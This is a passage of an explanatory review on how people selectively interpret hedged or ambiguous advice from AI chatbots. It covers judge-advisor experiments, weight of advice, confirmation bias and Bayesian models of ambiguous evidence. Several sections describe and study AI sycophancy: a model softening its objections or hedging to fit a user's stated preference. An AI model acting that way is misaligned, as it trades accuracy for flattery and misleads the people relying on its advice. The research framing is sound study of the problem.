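# How decision makers selectively read ambiguous advice from AI

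## What does it mean to read advice selectively?

Selective reading is the habit of interpreting unclear advice to fit a view one already holds. Psychologists have studied the broader tendency for decades, mostly with human advisors and written evidence. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for help with decisions. These models often give qualified, balanced answers that leave the reader to work out what to do. Here, the decision maker is the person who receives the advice and makes the final decision, and their initial leaning is the view or preference they held before seeing the advice.

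Suppose a transport director wants to open a new rail line in March and asks an AI whether the date is realistic. The AI answers that March "is possible, though there are real concerns about signal testing, and a later date may be prudent". The director tells the board that the AI considers March possible and has identified signal testing as the item to watch. The head of operations, who thinks March is reckless, tells the same board that the AI has real concerns and thinks a later date prudent. Both use the AI's words, but the director leaves out the later date and the head of operations leaves out "possible" and "may", so the board hears two opposite recommendations from the same answer.

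### Where the ambiguity comes from

Advice is ambiguous when a competent reader could take it as supporting more than one decision. Advice can be uncertain without being ambiguous. For example, "There is a 40 per cent chance that the signals will be ready by March, so plan for June" is uncertain about March but recommends only one plan. Several features of the AI's answer about March make it ambiguous.

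The word "possible" is a vague verbal probability, meaning a probability stated in words. The director can take it to mean "more likely than not" while the head of operations takes it to mean "not quite ruled out", and both readings fit ordinary English.

"May be prudent" contains a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, an experiment with 304 people, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) counted words such as "might", "possibly" and "could" as hedges and contrasted them with markers of certainty such as "clearly" and "proven". In the March answer, the hedge applies to the recommendation itself. The AI may be politely recommending delay, or it may be mentioning delay as an option without taking a position.

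The remark about signal testing leaves a condition unstated. March works if the tests finish in time and turn up nothing serious. Nobody in the exchange has checked whether they will, so each reader guesses based on their own expectations. More precise wording about the odds would not help much here, because somebody has to ask the signalling engineers.

Without its last clause, the reply would be a balanced answer. It would present March as possible and mention concerns without recommending either side, so the reader would have to decide which consideration mattered more.

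The AI's calm tone also makes it hard to tell how serious the problem is. "Real concerns" could describe late paperwork or a fault that lets two trains onto the same stretch of track. An engineer worried about such a fault would probably say so forcefully or refuse to sign.

### Four points at which advice and preference come to match

Suppose the director announces March and says that the AI's advice supported the date. March may have been a sound choice, with good grounds for both the director's preference and the AI's advice. If not, the match between the two could have arisen at any of four points.

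The AI may have fitted its answer to the user. If the director typed "We're hoping to open in March, can we make it work?", the AI might have softened its objections, and the director would get a slanted assessment even after reading the answer correctly. Hedging can be part of the slant. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier framework that counts hedging, and avoiding a direct recommendation, among the ways a model protects its user's self-image. It is less clear whether users see hedging that way. Rehani and colleagues began with hedging as one of nine candidate features of sycophancy, but none of the eight items in their final questionnaire concerns it.

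A second possibility is that the director misread the answer, understanding "go ahead" when the AI favoured delay. This is selective reading only if the errors lean towards what the reader already thought. Someone who misreads advice equally often in both directions is careless rather than selective.

The director may instead have understood the answer but given it too little influence, which is selective weighting. The director delays the opening by only three days after being told that a later date would be wise, but would have brought it forward by a month if told that February was feasible. Experimenters often express such movement as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

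Finally, the user may show selective adherence, which means acting on advice more often when it matches their existing beliefs or stereotypes. For example, the AI assesses ten proposed openings over several years, and the director follows its advice whenever it supports the preferred date and otherwise dismisses it as only a tool. Selective adherence overlaps with selective weighting, but it concerns what people do rather than what they come to believe. For instance, a director can privately conclude that a March opening has become unlikely and still announce March.

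### What a study has to record

A researcher who knows only the advice and the final decision cannot separate these cases, and first needs to record which way the person was leaning before the advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) asked 1,500 participants for their leanings on a series of decision problems, then randomly assigned them to chat with an ordinary AI, chat with one prompted to be more sycophantic, or have no chat. The group without a chat shows what people with each leaning would have chosen anyway. The study also measured how many arguments the AI raised for and against each person's leaning, which separates a slant in the advice from a change in the choice. To compare models, it sent 102 others the same 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 problems, with opposite leanings. A consistent difference between a model's answers to the two messages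 for a problem suggests that the stated leaning caused it.

To detect misreading, researchers also need to record what the reader thinks the advice recommends. Wu and colleagues had participants rate a claim from 0 to 100 per cent, with the neutral midpoint blocked, then read an AI answer whose side the researchers knew, then rate the claim again. On the same page as the second rating, participants also marked which side they thought the AI had taken. Their answers distinguish people who identified the AI's position correctly and rejected it from people who moved away from it after misidentifying it, and who may have believed they were following the advice.

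That check suits answers that take a side, but it fits the March answer less well because readers who must choose between "for" and "against" cannot report that the AI recommended neither. Ambiguous advice also doesn't always have a correct reading to score against. A better test is to show identical text to people with opposite leanings and see whether they describe it differently. It also helps to ask people what the advice said before they decide, since people who have just decided may describe it in a way that fits their decision.

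| Where the match arises | What researchers compare | What they would find |
|---|---|---|
| The AI fits its answer to the user | Answers to the same question from users with opposite leanings | The answers differ in the direction of the leaning |
| The user misreads the answer | Readings of one identical answer by users with opposite leanings | The readings divide along the initial leanings |
| The user underweights it | Changes in belief among people who read the advice correctly | Unwelcome advice moves them less than equally good welcome advice |
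| The user acts on it only when it suits | Actions across many cases, with the direction of advice assigned at random | People follow the advice more often when it matches their beliefs |

Asking participants whether the AI influenced them cannot replace these comparisons. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, treats people's opinion of the AI, their awareness of its influence and the change in their decisions as three separate outcomes.

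### Confirmation bias, motivated reasoning, automation bias and sycophancy

Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or remembering evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the research, Nickerson (1998) contrasts it with the work of a lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose. People with a confirmation bias usually do not know that they are being selective, and they can be selective even when they have no stake in the result. In an experiment by Peter Wason, for example, participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and tested only further sets of even numbers, so they never learned that the rule might be much broader.

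Evidence supports a belief only if it would be more likely with the belief true than with it false. Nickerson also notes that people often consider only how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true. When reading hedged advice such as "possible, though there are real concerns", the director may think that a careful AI would write this about a workable plan, without considering that it might write the same about an unworkable one.

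Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach, regardless of what they believed before. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. Kunda argues that the second goal affects which memories and rules people use, but does not let them believe whatever they like. They need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they do not notice how selectively they assembled it. An ambiguous answer makes such a justification easy to find. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists ambiguity among the conditions in which motivated reasoning seems especially common.

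A prior belief shapes how a person reads advice in confirmation bias, whereas a wish shapes it in motivated reasoning. The terms overlap somewhat, since Nickerson also allows for a motivated form of confirmation bias. The two are easiest to tell apart when a person's belief and wish conflict. Suppose an engineer wants trains to run in March but expects the signals to fail. The engineer will see the AI's answer as a warning if the belief governs the reading, and as encouragement if the wish does. The director is a poor test case, because the director both wants trains to run in March and thinks it feasible.

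Most real decision makers resemble the director, so researchers have trouble separating the effects of beliefs from those of wishes. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto that tried to do so. Participants reported whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of that policy, and only some of them knew its result. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias in their judgements. The separation is still incomplete, since people may believe that a policy works partly because they want it to.

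Automation bias is following a machine's output despite evidence against it. It can occur together with selective reading, even though a person with automation bias trusts the machine too much and a selective reader hears only their own view. A director does both if they take the March answer as approval, which the AI never gave, and then overrule the signalling engineers because "the AI has looked at this".

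Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a somewhat wider definition, under which even an answer with no factual errors can be sycophantic if affirming the user has replaced independent judgement. Politeness, warmth and honest agreement do not count by themselves. Under that definition, the March answer could be entirely true and still be sycophantic if the AI had played down the signalling problem because the director hoped for March.

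### Why the question is practical

People already take consequential questions to these systems. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, users turned to chatbots to make their own diagnoses and to learn more about lab results and treatments (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Nearly all who used chatbots for health found the information helpful, but a patient who has misread a hedged answer as reassurance may also find it helpful. Gallup found that one in five people who sought financial guidance used AI (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*). Conversational AI now also supports decisions in law and public administration (*Annie, Are You Okay?*).

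Many of these users are wary. Morga (2026), reporting on the same Gallup survey, writes that about three in ten US adults have at least some confidence in AI's expertise on money, and 3 per cent have a great deal. Their wariness may not protect them much, though. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much.

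Agreement from an AI can also make people more confident. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 participants short descriptions of symptoms and asked them to choose a diagnosis, receive a recommendation presented as an AI's, and choose again. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that half agreed with the participant's first choice and half did not. On a seven-point scale, average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 after agreement and fell only from 4.42 to 4.34 after disagreement. The fall was small because it averages people who kept their diagnosis and lost some confidence with people who switched and were slightly more confident in the new one. Participants did respond to disagreement, changing their diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of the cases where the recommendation contradicted them.

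Röthlingshöfer and colleagues worry about "false confirmation", in which user and AI are both wrong and their agreement entrenches the error. The AI recommendations they considered were clear, so the agreement was real. When the advice is ambiguous, the agreement may exist only in the reader's interpretation, and the AI may have made no mistake. The director can tell the board in good faith that an independent system has reviewed the March date, and the board may then see less reason to have the signals checked.

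## How far do people move towards advice?

In a judge-advisor experiment, the decision maker (the "judge") gives an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final one. Sniezek and Buckley introduced the design in 1995, and it has become the most common way to measure advice-taking.

Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) ran a typical version in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*. For each pair of European capitals, students at separate computers estimated the airline distance in kilometres and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Those in the advice groups then saw an earlier participant's estimate of the same distance. They then gave a second estimate, which could repeat the first, and rated their confidence again.

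Researchers use the three numbers from each round to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 118 has moved 18 of the 60 units towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.3. Staying at 100 would give a weight of 0, and switching to 160 would give 1. The final estimate is a weighted average of the advice and the first estimate, here 0.3 × 160 + 0.7 × 100. Because the weight is a share of the distance to the advice, researchers can compare tasks that use different units, such as kilometres and calories.

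### The typical weight

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true figure may be lower. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were less likely to be published, and researchers usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which also raises the average.

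Whether 0.39 is too low depends on how good the advice is. If the decision maker and the advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5, because averaging lets some of the errors cancel. More generally, if the decision maker's typical error is *s* and the advisor's is *a*, the best weight is *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²). This is 0.8 if the advisor's typical error is half the decision maker's, and close to zero if it is many times larger. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter by Matt Jaquiery, points out that many experiments do not report enough to work out the best weight. In those that do, people usually give advice less than the best weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

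People give more weight to advice when the advisor is described as better. Bailey and colleagues found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 when the description suggested low, neutral and high quality. The advice's actual accuracy did not independently predict its weight, but Bailey and colleagues could judge accuracy for only 35 per cent of their results. People also sometimes use advice when its description gives them no reason to. *Context of advice* describes an experiment in which participants gave some weight to numbers they knew came from a random number generator, about as much as they gave to advice from people not labelled as experts.

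How far people move also depends on the type of question. When participants had only neutral information about the advisor, they moved 35 per cent of the way towards the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55 per cent on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Whether a rail line can open in March is closer to a forecast than to a distance between cities, so the overall average may understate how far people move on such questions.

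### Why people favour their own estimate

One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but usually see only the advisor's number. A participant may remember a long flight between two cities and have no idea why the advisor gave a shorter distance. In line with this, *Context of advice* reports that participants gave advice more weight after listing reasons why it might be right, and less after listing reasons why it might be wrong. People also take more advice on hard tasks, such as guessing someone's weight from a blurred photograph, where they have less information of their own.

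Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their own number and adjust it too little. People may also overrate their own judgement. In experiments, participants who were made to feel powerful became more confident and gave less weight to advice, while making participants anxious had the opposite effect. These explanations can all be true at once. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* makes this point about anchoring and unequal access to reasons.

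*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) found that participants tended to average two other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, even though they received identical feedback about past accuracy. Egocentric discounting therefore does not come from a general inability to average.

*Context of advice* also describes a 2018 study by Trouche and colleagues, who secretly swapped participants' own estimates with the advice. Participants then discounted the number they had produced in favour of the one they believed was theirs. Better access to their own reasons does not easily explain this, because any reasons they had would have supported their original number. The result fits better with people overrating whatever they believe is their own opinion, although the number shown as theirs may also have become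 a new anchor.

Most participants in these experiments have no stake in whether two capitals are 1,400 or 1,900 kilometres apart, yet they still discount advice. A director who barely changes the planned opening date after an AI recommends a later one may therefore be discounting the advice as people do even when they have no stake in the answer. A test for selective weighting has to compare welcome and unwelcome advice that is equally far from the first estimate.

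### What an average can hide

An average weight of 0.3 can mean that a person typically moves about a third of the way towards advice. It can also mean that the person ignores the advice 70 per cent of the time and adopts it completely the other 30 per cent, as Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Soll and Larrick (2009) found evidence of such mixtures when they plotted individual weights and saw peaks at 0, at 1 and in between.

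Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe a statistical model, called a dual-hurdle model, that separates these responses. It treats advice-taking as two steps. The decision maker first declines the advice, adopts it or chooses to compromise, and only someone who compromises then decides how far to move. The average weight is therefore

average weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

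If 10 per cent of people adopt the advice, 50 per cent compromise with an average weight of 0.4 and the rest decline, the overall average is again 0.3. Researchers can use the model to tell whether a fall in the average comes from more people rejecting the advice or from smaller compromises.

In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the pattern varied widely between studies and people. In some studies, participants declined advice more often than they compromised.

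Love and colleagues found steadier behaviour when 89 people repeatedly estimated the proportions of two colours on a screen. Participants received a computer's recommendation in most rounds and learned the right answer each time. In two main phases, the researchers tested whether each person moved a constant share of the distance towards the advice, a larger share when the advice was further away, or a smaller share when it was further away. The constant share best described the behaviour of 77 participants in at least one phase and 36 in both.

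The familiar peaks at 0 and 1 appeared in their data only after they rounded out-of-range weights to those values, as researchers often do. Rounding probably does not explain the earlier peaks, since far fewer of Soll and Larrick's weights were out of range. The repeated task and constant feedback may instead have encouraged a consistent strategy.

An average weight can hide selective behaviour. One director might receive ten recommended opening dates, adopt the three welcome ones and ignore the other seven, while another moves 30 per cent of the way towards all ten. Both have an average weight of 0.3, but only the first is selective. Researchers can tell them apart only if they keep the individual responses and record which recommendations were welcome.

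### Near and distant advice

If people discount advice that conflicts with their own view, they should give less weight to advice that is further from that view. The evidence is mixed. Yaniv found this pattern in 2004, Hütter and Ache found the opposite in 2016, and Logg, Minson and Moore found no effect of distance in 2019.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the weight people give to advice does not rise or fall steadily with its distance from their initial estimate. In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that people gave less weight to very near and very distant advice than to advice in between (*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*). *Context of advice* describes a similar pattern in a 2013 study by Moussaïd and colleagues. Near advice left opinions unchanged but raised confidence, moderately distant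 advice changed opinions, and participants generally ignored very distant advice.

Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis of the 2015 data suggests that advice close to a person's first estimate gets a low weight because many people don't change their estimate at all. Someone who said 100 and sees 102 has little reason to change. Discounting very distant advice can also be reasonable, since such advice may be a sign of a poor advisor.

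Distance from a person's own opinion seems to matter more clearly when they have several opinions to choose from. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) showed participants two, four or eight opinions at once. Participants heavily discounted the ones furthest from their own. A reader does something similar when they find both "possible" and "real concerns" in an AI's answer and credit the part closer to their own view. The similarity is only partial, because the participants were weighing separate, clear numbers.

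People can move further towards advice because it is further from their initial view, without being any more receptive to it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, participants whose initial ranking of the options was further from the AI's changed their decisions more, even though they tended to rate its advice as less correct. Distance alone could produce the larger changes, since someone who gives advice a constant weight of 0.3 will move 3 units when it is 10 away and 18 units when it is 60 away.

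The formula works poorly when the advice is close to the first estimate. Small changes then produce extreme weights, and if the two numbers are identical the formula divides by zero. Yet agreement can still make people more confident. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* argues that researchers should record the probabilities people assign to all possible answers as well as their best guess. When a good advisor largely agrees with someone, the best guess hardly changes, so recording only that guess would miss any rise in confidence. The diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found such a rise after an apparent AI agreed with participants.

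### Choosing an advisor who agrees

People can also be selective before they see any advice, by choosing whom to ask. Jaquiery and Yeung studied this in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, which reports nine experiments with 360 participants in the final analysis. Some participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and others estimated when twentieth-century events happened. Each participant first received advice from two computer-generated advisors in turn, then chose which one to consult in each round.

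The advisors differed in how often they were right, how often they agreed with the participant's first answer, or both. In the dots experiment on agreement, for example, both advisors were right about 71 per cent of the time, but one agreed with participants in 77 per cent of rounds and the other in 52 per cent. In some of the date experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each round of the learning phase. The table shows how often participants chose the advisor named in the left-hand column.

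| Advisor chosen | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, over less accurate | 57% | 45%* | 67% |
| More agreeing, over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52%* |
| Agreeing, over accurate | 46%* | 51%* | 17% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

Without feedback, participants preferred the more agreeable advisor in both tasks. Jaquiery and Yeung also expected them to choose an agreeing advisor over an accurate one, but found no overall preference. Some participants always chose the accurate advisor, some always chose the agreeing one, and many chose each some of the time. With feedback, they chose the accurate advisor 83 per cent of the time.

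The evidence is weaker that feedback removes the preference for agreement itself. The fall from 63 to 52 per cent in the middle row could easily be due to chance. The fall from 51 to 17 per cent in the bottom row is much too large to be due to chance, so feedback clearly helps when one advisor is much more accurate than the other.

Preferring agreement can be reasonable, because if two people judge independently and both do better than chance, a more accurate advisor will agree with the decision maker more often. Agreement stops being a useful sign of accuracy when the advisor shares the decision maker's biases or tailors the advice to them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants without feedback tended to trust advisors who shared their biases, and to be more influenced by them. The transport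 director is in a similar position, since nobody will know whether March was realistic until the date is close.

### AI advisors and human advisors

In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people gave numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. They called this "algorithm appreciation". Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis traced the effect to the first step of their model. Participants were more likely to adopt the algorithm's number outright, rather than moving further towards it when they compromised.

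Earlier work had suggested the opposite. *Context of advice* cites a 2009 study of stock forecasts by Önkal and colleagues, in which people gave identical advice less weight when it was labeled as coming from a statistical model instead of a human expert. Comparing the algorithm with an expert instead of an ordinary person may explain some of the conflict, since people give an expert's advice more weight.

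These studies came before people could discuss a decision with a chatbot, and newer results do not consistently show that people move further towards advice from AI than from humans. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated weights of 0.65 for an "enterprise" AI, 0.55 for a "personal" AI and 0.55 for a human expert. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the experiment does not establish that people favour any of the three.

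In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI or another person, or decided without advice. They rated the AI advisors as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also as more sycophantic. The AIs shared more facts and stated their opinions more often, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People can apparently think highly of an AI's advice without acting on it, although the average could also have stayed the same because some people gave more and others gave less.

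*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on how people respond to AI advice. "DGP" stands for "data-generating process", here the unknown process that produces the AI's recommendations. In the experiment, 377 US residents each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then told them either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could revise their estimate. Participants could earn a bonus for accurate estimates, and their initial and revised estimates were equally likely to determine it. Half of the participants also learned how accurate the AI was.

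On average, people moved only 7 percentage points towards the recommendation, but the amount depended heavily on what they had thought before:

- When the AI confirmed an estimate that was already near 0 or 100 per cent, participants hardly moved.
- When the AI said "over" to people whose estimate was at most 10 per cent, the average rose from 2.5 to 31.8 per cent.
- When it said "under" to people whose estimate was at least 90 per cent, the average fell from 97.6 to 77.6 per cent.
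- When it contradicted people who were within 10 points of an even chance, they moved by about 8 points.

People did not simply dismiss unwelcome recommendations. Those who disagreed most strongly with the AI moved furthest towards it, but on average they stayed on their original side of 50 per cent. In a yes-or-no decision, many of them could have moved a long way towards the AI and still made the same choice.

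Someone who took their first estimate at face value and applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, would move much further from a middling estimate than from an extreme one. The AI said "over" for about 83 per cent of people who were over 21 and 30 per cent of those who were not, so hearing "over" should raise an estimate of 45 per cent to about 69 per cent, but an estimate of 2.5 per cent only to about 7 per cent. Participants did roughly the reverse. Their large moves from extreme estimates may still have been sensible if they realised that they had been overconfident.

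Kovach and colleagues found that the results fit better with models in which people treat the recommendation as a condition their belief should meet. Someone who is told "over" and already thinks the person is probably over 21 meets the condition, so they have no reason to change their estimate. Across all participants, average movement towards "over" stopped once the initial estimate of the chance that the person was over 21 was above 62 per cent. Average movement towards "under" stopped once that estimate was below 31 per cent. Individuals varied, and fewer than half clearly showed such a cut-off.

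Participants would have been right more often if they had followed the AI more closely. The AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, while their answers were right 62 per cent of the time before the advice and 66 per cent after it. Telling them how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they updated their answers. The experiment had no human advisors, so it did not test whether people respond to human advice in the same way.

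An upcoming trial, *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice* (Nguyen, 2026), will test how much people rely on an AI when its reliability is unclear. Nguyen plans to have 300 people estimate the calories in photographed meals with an AI's help. Some will read that the AI was accurate in 80 of 100 cases, some that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of 100, and some will read nothing about its accuracy. Nguyen predicts that the range will make people who dislike ambiguity rely on the AI less and people who like ambiguity rely on it more. The trial was registered on 31 August 2026 and is due to end on 31 December, and its registry entry lists no results.

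### When the advice is not a number

Even in Nguyen's trial, only the AI's reliability is ambiguous, because its advice is a definite number of calories. The same is true of most judge-advisor experiments. Participants may distrust an advisor who says 160, but they are unlikely to think the advisor said 120. The method therefore suits measuring how people weigh advice, but it leaves them little room to misread it.

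In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, the recommendations were in words rather than numbers. Someone who moves from 2.5 to 31.8 per cent after reading "More likely Over 21" gives the advice a weight of about 0.6 if they take the words to mean a 51 per cent chance, but only about 0.3 if they take them to mean near certainty. The researcher cannot tell which weight is right without asking the person what they thought the AI meant.

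Some experiments check that participants have read the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation. Before making their final decision, they had to select the features that the AI had highlighted. This catches people who skip the explanation, but not people who read it carefully and misjudge how favourable it is.

The March answer shows the full problem because there is no agreed date to enter as the advice. If the director and the head of operations each chose the date they thought the AI had recommended, both could believe they had followed its advice completely.

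## When is it a mistake to read unclear advice in the light of one's own view?

The director and the head of operations take opposite advice from the March answer, each in line with what they already thought. Neither has necessarily made a mistake, because people use what they know to understand almost any sentence. A reader makes a mistake when they guess what unclear advice meant and then count the guess as new evidence.

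### What a careful reader would conclude

Bayes' rule shows how far a message should change a belief. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that March is feasible divided by the probability that it is not. A director who thinks March is 70 per cent likely to be feasible starts with odds of 7 to 3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this message if March is feasible divided by the probability of getting it if March is not. If an advisor who is right 70 per cent of the time says "feasible", the ratio is also 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the director new odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of about 84 per cent. If the advisor is equally likely to send the message in either case, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind.

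Suppose this advisor's answer is smudged and reads "March is no_ feasible", where the missing letter could be a "w" or a "t". The director puts the probability that the advisor approved March at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so "now" is the better guess. For the head of operations, who thinks March is only 30 per cent likely to be feasible, the same calculation gives 0.42, so "not" is the better guess. Both guesses are reasonable, even though they are opposites.

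Yet neither reader has learned anything about March. The director should put the probability at 84 per cent if the word was "now" and at 50 per cent if it was "not". Weighting those figures by 0.58 and 0.42 gives 70 per cent, the director's starting figure.

Most hedges are more informative than a smudge. Suppose an AI writes "possible, though there are real concerns" twice as often about unworkable dates as about workable ones. The likelihood ratio in favour of a workable date is then one half, so the director's confidence in the date should fall from 70 to 54 per cent and the head of operations' from 30 to 18. They would still disagree, but both should become more doubtful. Few users know how often an AI hedges about good plans and about bad ones, and they need to know this to read a hedge correctly.

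### Doubting an advisor who says something surprising

People can also reasonably use their own view to judge the advisor. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend in Berkeley, California, who reports a coyote near her house. Coyotes live in the nearby hills, so the report is easy to believe. If the same friend reports a polar bear, the listener assumes she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. It would be foolish to believe both reports equally, even though treating them differently looks like confirmation bias.

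Gentzkow and Shapiro built a 2006 model of the news media on the idea that people who are unsure how reliable a source is find it less credible when it contradicts their beliefs. The same reasoning applies to an unfamiliar AI. Suppose the director thinks the AI is equally likely to be a good advisor, right 90 per cent of the time, or a useless one, right half the time. A good advisor would say "not feasible" with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, and a useless one with probability 0.5. Hearing "not feasible" should therefore lower the director's estimate that the AI is good from 50 to 40 per cent, while hearing "feasible" should raise it to 57. The head of operations should draw the opposite conclusions.

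These doubts justify only limited resistance to the advice. After hearing "not feasible", the director's confidence in March should still fall from 70 to 50 per cent. If the director knew that the AI was good, that confidence would fall to 21 per cent. Doubt about the advisor makes the drop smaller, but a warning should not raise the director's confidence unless the director thinks the advisor is wrong more often than right.

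### Storing a guess as if the message had been clear

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models a reader who goes wrong after making a reasonable guess. Either A or B is true, and the reader receives a series of messages about which. Some messages clearly favour A or B and are right more often than not. Others are ambiguous and turn up equally often whichever is true, so a reader with a perfect memory would learn nothing from them. The reader in the model takes each ambiguous message as favouring whichever currently seems likelier, then forgets that it was ambiguous and updates as if it had been clear.

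In the March example, the director starts at 0.7, the head of operations at 0.3, and the message favours neither side. Suppose each remembers it as a clear message supporting their own view, of a kind that is right 70 per cent of the time. The director's odds then go from 7:3 to 49:9, and the head of operations' odds from 3:7 to 9:49. They end near 0.84 and 0.16, although neither should have moved. A second uninformative message, treated the same way, takes them to 0.93 and 0.07.

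| What the readers receive, and what they do with it | Director | Head of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A message that favours neither side, treated correctly | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The same message, stored as clear support for their own view | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Two such messages, both stored that way | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| A hedge that is twice as common for unworkable dates, treated correctly | 0.54 | 0.18 |
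| A clear "feasible" from an advisor who is right 70% of the time | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The error can also cancel out clear evidence. Fryer and colleagues give an example in which A is true and clear messages are right two-thirds of the time. Two readers start out 75 and 25 per cent confident in A. After three clear messages for A, one for B, three ambiguous messages and a blank one, they are 99 and 14 per cent confident. If they had ignored the ambiguous messages, they would be 92 and 57 per cent confident, and both would think A more likely.

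More evidence does not always correct the error. Suppose March is feasible but a reader believes it is not. That reader stores a message as "feasible" only when it is clear and correct. If clear messages are right 70 per cent of the time and a share π of all messages is ambiguous, the reader stores 0.7 × (1 − π) of the messages as "feasible". Once π exceeds about 29 per cent, this is fewer than half, and the false belief tends to grow stronger. Two people who see the same messages can then become almost certain of opposite conclusions.

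Early messages matter more than later ones, because the reader interprets later ambiguous messages in light of them. A director who leans only slightly towards March and first receives two clear warnings will read the next few hedged answers as warnings too. In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found support for a similar account in an experiment on financial advice. Their model predicts that confirmation bias will strengthen clients' first impressions of an adviser. Almost two-thirds of participants made choices that fitted a model of limited memory, in which people use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

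People may fall into this habit because it works well in the short run. Someone who must act immediately does best to choose the likelier meaning, and Fryer and colleagues prove that this rule is nearly optimal for someone who cares little about long-run learning. They also show that a patient person with the same limited memory could do very well by interpreting ambiguous messages at random for a while before starting to follow their own view. It is easier for a director who can remember which messages were ambiguous, because they can plan around the likelier meaning of the AI's answer without becoming any more confident about March.

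Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag published an earlier model of confirmation bias in 1999, in which a person misreads evidence against their current belief as support with some fixed probability. This person too can become convinced of something false if they misread evidence often enough. When there are only two possibilities, the two models are mathematically equivalent, because storing an ambiguous message as support has the same effect as misreading a contrary one.

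The models imply different remedies, however. Rabin and Schrag do not explain why people misread evidence, and in their model a reader can misread even a perfectly clear warning. In the model by Fryer and colleagues, ambiguity causes the misreading, so an AI that wrote more clearly would reduce misreading.

### Do people read this way?

Fryer and colleagues tested their model online with 608 people, using a method that Lord, Ross and Lepper introduced in a 1979 study of mixed evidence. Participants first rated their own view, from −8 to +8, on whether human activity causes rising temperatures or whether the death penalty deters murder. They then read six short summaries of real research on the topic. In a pilot, other people had rated two of these as strongly in favour, two strongly against and two in between. After each summary, participants rated what it showed, without being able to look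 back at it. At the end they gave their own view again, then repeated the process for the other topic.

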